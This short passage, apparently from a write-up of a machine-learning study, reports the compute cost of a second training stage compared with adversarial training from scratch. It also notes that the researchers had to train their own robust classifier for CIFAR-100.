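The second stage of training brings the total compute to 1.05 to 1.56 times that of adversarial training from scratch, but it needs a robust classifier to start from. Yin and colleagues downloaded robust classifiers for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet but had to train their own for CIFAR-100, as a developer would for most other subjects.
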